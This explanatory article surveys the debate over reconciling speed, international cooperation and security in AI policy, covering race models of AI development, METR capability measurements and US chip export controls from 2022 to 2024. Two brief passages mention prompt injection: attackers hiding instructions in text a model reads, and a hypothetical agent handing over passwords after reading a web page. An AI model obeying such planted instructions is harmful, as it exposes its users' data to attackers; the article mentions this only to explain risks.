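# Speed, International Cooperation and Security in AI Policy: The Debate over Whether They Can Be Reconciled

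## What speed, cooperation and security mean, and where they conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the laws, public spending, trade rules and diplomacy that governments use to try to shape how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Governments commonly have three aims. They want their own industries to develop and adopt AI quickly, for economic growth and military strength, they want other countries' help with risks that cross borders, and they want to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from rival states and criminals. Officials, scholars and company executives disagree about whether one government can achieve all three at once, and about how much of one aim it must give up to get more of another.

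Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers train these models by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, through long calculations on specialised chips. The processing power this takes is called compute, and developers also need it to run the models for customers. US firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about ten per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs.

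Some developers keep their model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall. Governments can restrict the supply of chips more easily than the spread of model files. Export controls require sellers to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since 2022.

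### The three aims

Speed can mean the pace at which developers make models more capable, or the pace at which companies, armies and government agencies adopt them. A country may lead in development and lag in adoption. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, argued in its podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the contest with China may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

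Cooperation means arrangements between governments to reduce the risks of AI. Light forms include a telephone line for warnings and an exchange of test methods. Common technical standards are more demanding, and a treaty with verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying, is the most demanding. Allies can do much of this among themselves. The dispute is over cooperation between rivals, above all the United States and China.

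Security, as a policy aim, means keeping dangerous capabilities from people and states that would use them to do harm. Speakers also use the word for several related things, which need to be distinguished.

### AI safety, AI security and national security

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems that fail, behave in unintended ways or escape human direction. AI security means protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, and protecting people and states from hostile use of AI. The difference is whether someone intends the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. As a safety measure, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob can recompute it to check whether noise has garbled the message. The checksum doesn't protect against an attacker who rewrites the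 message and attaches a new checksum to match. For that, Alice needs a security measure, a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may behave well in ordinary traffic and still be vulnerable to hackers.

A hacker who takes over a car can crash it, so a security breach can become a safety failure. Safety failures can also weaken security. If a model follows whatever instructions it encounters, attackers can exploit it by hiding instructions in the text it reads. Some measures improve one but weaken the other. Lin and colleagues note that greater transparency helps engineers find faults but may also show attackers where a model is weak.

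Policy documents define "safety" and "security" in different ways. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners are inconsistent in how they define both terms. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a matter of safety. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) does the same. It uses "safety" for problems ranging from catastrophic misuse to bias and labour market disruption, and "security" only for the integrity of the models. Some documents therefore treat a criminal's use of a chatbot to plan a cyberattack as a safety problem, while others treat it as a security problem.

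National security is the protection of a state, including its military position relative to other states. AI security contributes to it, since a stolen model can strengthen an adversary. But a state may also pursue national security by denying chips to a rival, which does not make any model safer, or by rushing a half-tested system into military use, which makes accidents more likely. An official who defends a measure "on security grounds" may mean any of these.

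The choice between "security" and "safety" also affects speed. Siddharth Yadav, writing for the think tank ORF Middle East, observes that regulators can pursue security in the short term by enforcing existing cybersecurity and data protection law, whereas safety rules may take years of consultation, as the European Union's AI Act did. He counts Britain among the countries that have chosen security, citing its February 2025 decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

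### How fast capabilities grow

A widely used measure of speed is the time horizon, estimated by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

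Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the model can replace two hours of anybody's job, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that models do worse on messier work.

In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

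The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than ten per cent in every variant. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. If that is right, the recent doublings, all above the half-hour mark, represent more progress than some of the earlier ones.

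### Where the aims conflict

Speed and security conflict because testing takes time. Someone has to test whether a model could help a criminal attack a power grid, and a developer that waits for the result releases the model later. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation, and a careful developer would want other tests too. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier advances by about nine per cent in two weeks and by nearly 80 per cent in three months. A short test therefore sets a developer back only slightly, especially if it trains its next model in the meantime, but a long halt sets it back much further. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, now thinks some of that larger setback is worth accepting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks has time to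 keep up.

Cooperation requires disclosure, which may help a rival. For example, Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access to confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. The stakes are higher between states. Chatham House, a British institute of international affairs, judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes.

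Speed also conflicts with cooperation, because a common rule binds the leader too. If every country agreed to hold each frontier model for three months of tests, the country with the best models would give up three months of their use. Its lead need not shrink if everybody kept the agreement, but it could lose that lead if a rival cheated. Chatham House sees little reason for the United States to take that chance, since it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses. The country behind has a similar worry. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough that the other side faces limits too. Researchers have used formal race models to study this incentive since the 2010s.

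### Where they support each other

These aims can also support one another, because sharing a security warning can help keep deployment going. Suppose a developer discovers that a common type of AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, will hand over passwords after reading a certain kind of web page. If the developer's government warns other governments, their companies can fix the flaw in days. If it keeps quiet and criminals find the flaw first, the damage may lead several countries to order such agents, including the developer's own, off the market.

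Wiaterek and colleagues make a related argument about developing countries, where they see safety and security as necessary for lasting innovation. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual output, a loss that better protection might have reduced. They also cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, whose institutional backing and strong security reassured users and helped it to spread. Neither example involved frontier AI, and both concern the speed of adoption, so a company racing to build the next model could accept the argument and still see no benefit in waiting.

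*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further, treating innovation and security as complements in general and rejecting the idea that a country gains security by giving up regulation. It explains what is wrong with that idea but leaves the design of rules that would advance both innovation and security to later work.

### The parties

The US government has put speed first since 2025, and President Donald Trump warned in September 2026 that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. China's government directs its AI laboratories more closely and also seeks economic and security advantages from rapid development. The European Union has the world's most ambitious AI rules but depends on technology designed elsewhere, which Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) calls a paradox. Middle powers, meaning states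 with some influence but no leading AI industry, and developing countries mostly want access to chips, data and models, which makes them less keen on strict rules. AI companies hold most of the information a regulator would need and have commercial reasons to resist costly disclosure. Those who want development slowed or stopped range from campaigners for a moratorium to executives such as Amodei, who asks only for a slower pace.

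### A strong claim and a weaker one

The strong claim is that no government can fully achieve speed, cooperation and security at the same time. The weaker claim is that only some measures force a choice between these aims, so a government that picks its measures well can often advance one aim without much loss to the others.

Writers who favour the strong claim like the word "trilemma", which means a choice among three goods of which one can have at most two. The three goods differ from author to author. Mallaby wrote an essay about American policymakers with Sebastian Elbaum for *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026, which the Council on Foreign Relations lists under the title *The AI Trilemma*. Mallaby says these policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive. Social Europe's trilemma consists of democracy, control and competitiveness. Mallaby writes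 that his three goals pull against each other "in certain respects", which is closer to the weaker claim than the word "trilemma" suggests.

The case for the strong claim rests mainly on incentives. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between laboratories, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. They know the pressure firsthand, but some also profit if the public believes that nobody can slow down. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that each party chooses sensibly for itself, but the result is worse for all and nobody can enforce a better bargain. It concludes that coordinating on AI is harder than controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons was. The paper acknowledges that two of the five conditions in its argument rest on informal reasoning about frontier AI.

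Chatham House calls cooperation "near impossible" and expects lasting rules to come only after a crisis, if at all. This judgement reflects present politics, and a crisis or a change of government could overturn it. Wagman argues that the United States and China could agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other. Her proposal depends on whether each side can check the other without either having to reveal more than it is willing to.

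The strong claim depends on what "in full" means. If full speed means no delay at all, a single day of testing proves the claim but tells a government nothing useful. The claim matters only if the sacrifice is large, which depends on how valuable a lead is. On one view, which Mallaby associates especially with Anthropic, rivals will never catch up with the owner of the first model able to write its own successor, so two weeks might decide the contest. Mallaby himself expects caution and internal politics to slow every organisation that adopts AI, however good the model. In that case, a few weeks of testing would barely set a country back, and the hard choices would be limited to measures such as long halts and letting foreigners inspect model weights.

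## Race models and the first case for cooperation, 2013 to 2022

In *Racing to the Precipice*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the fear of a reckless AI race into a small mathematical model. They assumed that the first team to build a true AI would gain enormous power, and asked how many precautions each team would give up to be first. Several later models build on this one.

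### The model

Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level alone then determines the chance of disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that hits everyone.

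In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity". At enmity 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety below s − d. The laggard would then win, with a chance of success just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is enmity, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking pays only if

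s − d > s(1 − e), which means s > d/e.

If the leader sets its safety level above d/e, its lead divided by enmity, the laggard overtakes it. The leader has no reason to go below d/e, since it already wins there and less safety would only add to the risk. Its equilibrium safety level is therefore d/e, capped at 1, which is the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead would have the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the laggard's, so how careful the leader can be depends on how much the laggard fears losing.

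The same numbers give both sides a reason to cooperate. At enmity 0.8, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.2, four times as much for each. But the laggard would be tempted to cheat, because by lowering its safety to just under 0.8 it could overtake the careful leader and expect a payoff of nearly 0.8. An agreement would need some way to detect or penalize cheating.

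### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. They let chance set each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
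|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability has little reason to cut precautions, at least against a single rival. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If all capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut precautions when they are evenly matched. Close matches are more common than contests in which every team is weak, so public knowledge is usually riskier than private knowledge. The reverse can be true when capability matters little and enmity is moderate. With two teams, and maximum capability and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent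 if all capabilities are public.

In this model the higher score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and applied the model to two states. They added "decisiveness", or how reliably a small lead in score brings victory. Under their formula, a state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at decisiveness 1, 73 per cent at 5 and 88 per cent at 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the lead divided by enmity, the same result as in the original model.

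Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is decisive. In one set of simulations with enmity at 0.9, the turning point was a decisiveness of 6. In a less decisive race, luck matters more and a small cut in safety gains a state less, so evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities stop cutting safety. Under secrecy, a weak state doesn't learn that it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks. They expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows how much further effort will achieve, and high near the end. If so, governments should be open about capabilities early and more guarded later.

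Their historical illustrations are less convincing than the mathematics. They attribute the American missile build-up after 1958 to secrecy, which led the US Air Force to believe wrongly that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But most of the build-up came after the United States learned that it was in front. By 1961 it knew that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. The space race fits better. President Eisenhower had not hurried the American satellite programme, but he gave it priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and everyone could see how close the contest was.

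### Changing the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, asked what would lead competing companies to keep up their precautions. Some of their reasoning also applies to states. A company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable investment in safety and "defects" if it doesn't. To decide, it considers how likely its rival is to cooperate and what it would gain or lose in each case.

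Suppose a company gets 3 if both it and its rival are careful, 1 if neither is, 4 if it alone cuts corners and 0 if it alone is careful. The company then does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, even if it fully trusts the rival to be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose customers leave a company that alone cuts corners, so that it gets 2 instead of 4. Being careful is now the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If being careful alone also brings 0.5 instead of 0, that likelihood only has to be above one in three.

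Askell and colleagues identify five factors that favour cooperation: trust, large gains when everyone is careful, small losses for a party that is careful alone, little reward for exploiting another party's care, and heavy losses when nobody is careful. They propose encouraging cooperation by correcting false beliefs about AI, doing safety research jointly, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high standards, for instance with early access to new computing hardware. Scrutiny works best if the parties open up gradually, because no single step then offers a large reward for cheating. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Keeping such a promise would reduce the number of racing teams, which Armstrong and colleagues also recommend.

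Drug companies also compete to be first, and Askell and colleagues think they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. Self-regulation has a mixed record. The body through which American nuclear operators inspect one another has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. This seriously limits how far the argument applies to states, because no regulator has authority over the United States and China. They would have to change each other's incentives through inspection, trade or the threat of retaliation.

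Sharing the gains is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study a commitment by AI developers to share very large winnings. In the worked example, if the leader promises the laggard 0.4 of the value of success, the laggard's enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The leader's expected payoff after paying the laggard rises from 0.25 to 0.3. However, the laggard has to believe the promise, and the winner of a decisive race might be too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

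### The danger of race language

In 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set itself the goal of leading by 2030. These statements led to talk of an arms race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of a race from the risks of describing AI development as one. It warned that both the race and the description could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely, and it looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the arms race view was mistaken and added risks of its own.

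The race models suggest how words could have this effect. States choose their precautions based on what they believe about a rival's strength and how bad losing would be, and those beliefs can be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. If officials repeatedly hear that the loser of an AI race will live under the winner's rule, their enmity may rise even if the technology has not changed.

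But the effect of race rhetoric is hard to separate from the effect of the competition it describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric reflects real shifts, such as research groups competing for a small pool of talent. A government with a close and hostile rival would still have reason to hurry if everyone stopped saying "race". Even so, the argument that the rhetoric fuels competition has lasted. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes Verity Harding, a former policy chief at the AI company DeepMind, who calls the zero-sum framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology executives promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Their commercial interest in the claim is a good reason to check it but doesn't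 make it false.

### The case for leading

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, took the competition as a fact and concluded that the United States had to win it. Its 2021 final report argued that democracies must lead in AI and recommended keeping American chip-making at least two generations ahead of China's. The Commission also wanted China and Russia to commit to letting only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so it did not think that seeking leadership ruled out all cooperation.

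The Armstrong model lends the Commission some support, because a longer lead allows the leader to take more precautions. But measures to lengthen the lead may also frighten the laggard. If the United States doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, and China's enmity doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 as a result, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

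A separate argument is that it matters who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, by analogy with war, where democracies tend to be more careful about casualties. On that assumption, a democratic winner is safer. However, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, so it loses some of the caution that made its victory preferable.

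### Dropping the shared assumptions

All these models assume that precautions slow a team down, which is still a common assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, treats safety as "a tax on capability". Yet some precautions pay for themselves. A model that reliably does what its users ask is safer and also sells better. Suppose that in the worked example no level of safety up to 0.5 slows a team down. The laggard then gains nothing by going below 0.5, and with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 the leader can raise safety to 0.7, where it previously chose 0.25. Competition then threatens only the precautions that do slow a team down, such as months of testing or a decision not to release a model, and an agreement would do most good by covering those.

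Buyers might also reward precautions that take time, but Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system well enough to do so. They also note that coming first is not always an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research at little cost. If so, developers gain less from rushing and have less reason to race in the first place.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race has one finish line. Askell and colleagues think AI developers may simply be racing to stay ahead, with no end point. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many separate AI arms races, because AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than it resembles a weapon. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster but may lose their gains in a setback. Because the harm falls on the developer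 who took the risk, developers in this model have a reason for caution that Armstrong's teams lack. In Armstrong's model, a disaster harms everyone equally.

In a long race, close rivals still have an incentive to cut corners, so the findings about leads and enmity still hold, though less strongly. Cooperation becomes easier, because each side can respond to the other's conduct and a party that cheats may lose its partner's restraint later. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants did respond to what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They were playing a simplified game, without the advisers or intelligence services that governments rely on.

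The warning about too much information is weakest when the race has many rounds, because Armstrong and colleagues studied information about how strong a rival is, while reciprocity depends on knowing whether the rival is taking precautions. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which has no single finish line, firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they can't observe each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to stop first. A government could therefore favour inspection of a rival's safety measures and still prefer that neither side publish how close it is to a breakthrough. Very fast progress would weaken this case for cooperation, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, because a contest that ends within a few months leaves little time to build trust or retaliate.

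Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each state as a single player, but much of the racing takes place between companies. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race as one between mostly American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though the count doesn't show how many are near the frontier.

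Counting companies as teams raises the risk in the Armstrong model. At enmity 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 per cent when all capabilities are public, and from zero to 60 per cent when none are known. A treaty between two governments would restrain such a race only if each government could bind its own companies. But the United States could also regulate its companies without a treaty, as Chatham House points out. If it required the same tests of every company, none would gain on another by skipping them.

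## The first chip export controls, October 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to all of China. Senior US officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*. BIS tightened the rule in October 2023 and tried to extend it to most of the world in January 2025.

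### Why chips became the point of control

AI developers need data, skilled staff, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest of these to withhold, because it requires physical chips that few companies can make. Nvidia and a few other US companies design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them with machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

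Training also takes many chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the period, can in theory perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 8,000 years. Finishing in three months would require about 32,000 of them. Smuggling a few dozen chips in a suitcase therefore makes little difference to frontier training, though an organised trade in thousands might.

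### The rule of October 2022

The US government's official reasons for the controls were military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. It also said that China was removing the barriers between its civilian and military industries, which made it hard for exporters to tell where a product would end up. The bureau therefore controlled chips by performance and destination, even if the buyer had no known military use for them.

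Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met both a processing performance threshold of 4,800, on a scale explained below, and an interconnect speed threshold of 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers spread a training run over thousands of chips that must constantly share results. Officials were to presume that most licence applications should be denied.

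Most of these chips come from factories outside the United States, so an ordinary export rule would not have covered them. The bureau relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or machinery. For example, a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools to make an AI chip designed by a Chinese company needs a US licence if the chip is over the thresholds and the factory knows it is going to China.

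The bureau applied a broader version of this rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign buyers. They included seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese plants make the most advanced chips, even with equipment that contained nothing American.

### How to calculate a chip's TPP

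The 2022 rule multiplied a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it worked on. Exporters complained that the instructions allowed several answers, so the bureau rewrote them in 2023 and named the result total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can theoretically perform each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so an exporter can take the operations per second from a data sheet and multiply by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Gains from sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros, don't count.

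Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the speed doubles, so the TPP is the same. The chip exceeded the performance limit by four per cent, and its interconnect speed was exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it in China.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same TPP of 4,992 but an interconnect speed of only 400 gigabytes a second. It needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits. Nvidia similarly modified the H100 to make the H800, which Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee described as a degraded H100 developed specifically to comply with the controls.

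### The rule of October 2023

The bureau closed this gap a year later. It dropped the interconnect test around which, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, Nvidia had designed its Chinese products. In its place the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. For sales to China the thresholds worked like this:

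| Type of chip | Threshold | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Data-centre chip | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| Other chip, such as a gaming chip | TPP of 4,800 or more | Notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |

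The density test is meant to stop a manufacturer from cutting a powerful chip into smaller ones and selling the pieces. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and therefore a density of about 6. If Nvidia divided the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, so each would still need a licence. Four equal chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would fall outside the rule, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

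Nvidia then designed the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its silicon, like the H100's, measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. The H20 was just below both thresholds for notice, a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it freely.

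But TPP does not measure memory, which often limits inference (running a trained model for its users). The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* found that the H20 was 20 per cent faster at inference than the banned H100, despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. Inference has also become part of training, since developers now improve models by having them generate many answers and train on them. A limit on TPP therefore restrained China less than one would expect from TPP alone.

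The 2023 rule also covered buyers outside China, where Chinese companies had used subsidiaries to buy chips and run data centres. The bureau extended the licence requirement to other countries that it considered a security or diversion risk, but officials were to presume approval for most buyers there. An exporter also needed a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere, even to a close US ally, if it knew that the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers, and the bureau only asked for comments on how to address this.

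### The case for slowing China down

The controls were meant to preserve America's technological lead as well as keep chips out of weapons laboratories. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Its earlier aim had been to stay only a couple of generations ahead. If AI determines future military strength, the argument goes, a rival that trains weaker models and runs fewer copies of them is less dangerous, whatever its intentions.

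Others added an argument from AI safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would give the United States time to get safety right. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, but the chip rules did not require American companies to spend the extra time on safety, and those companies were still racing one another.

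The time gained was also limited. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls export controls "speed bumps" and predicts that they will weaken China only in the short term. It advises the United States to use that time to extend its technological lead, because American power to regulate foreign factories depends on their need for American technology. On this view, the controls are a reason to move faster, which leaves little of that time for safety work.

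### The objections

Critics warned that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry, and some evidence supports them. CSET, which tracked more than 180 Chinese AI chip products, found that Huawei had brought chips comparable to the A100 to market even though it was already on the Entity List. But China had subsidised its chipmakers for years before 2022, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The controls probably made that effort more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. TSMC had also made some of Huawei's chips, so Huawei's products are weaker evidence of Chinese manufacturing skill. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* later argued that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia.

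Exporters feared losing a large market. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that Chinese and other foreign products would fill the gap, and other companies warned that foreign manufacturers would design American parts out of their products. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes, but it rejected calls for a longer notice period because six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Nvidia had earned roughly a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre revenue in China and the other affected countries. That share fell sharply after October 2023, but strong demand elsewhere still more than tripled its data-centre revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2024. Allies bore costs too, as Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023 after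 American pressure.

A third objection was that a government trying to hold back another country's AI industry would find it harder to persuade that country to discuss shared risks, let alone open its laboratories to inspectors. China's foreign ministry called the 2022 rule an abuse of export controls to preserve American technological hegemony, and China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December.

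China then used a chokepoint of its own. It produces about 98 per cent of the world's primary gallium and most of its germanium, which are used in radar, fibre optics and some specialised chips. From August 2023 China required a licence to export either metal. On 2 December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

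China retaliated with these trade measures but did not withdraw from all discussion of AI risk. Two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, Chinese officials attended the first AI safety summit in Britain. The controls evidently didn't prevent talks. It is harder to establish whether they made China less willing to accept anything more demanding, because relations were already bad for other reasons, including Taiwan.

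### What reached China

By the end of 2024 Chinese companies had obtained large numbers of advanced chips in at least four ways.

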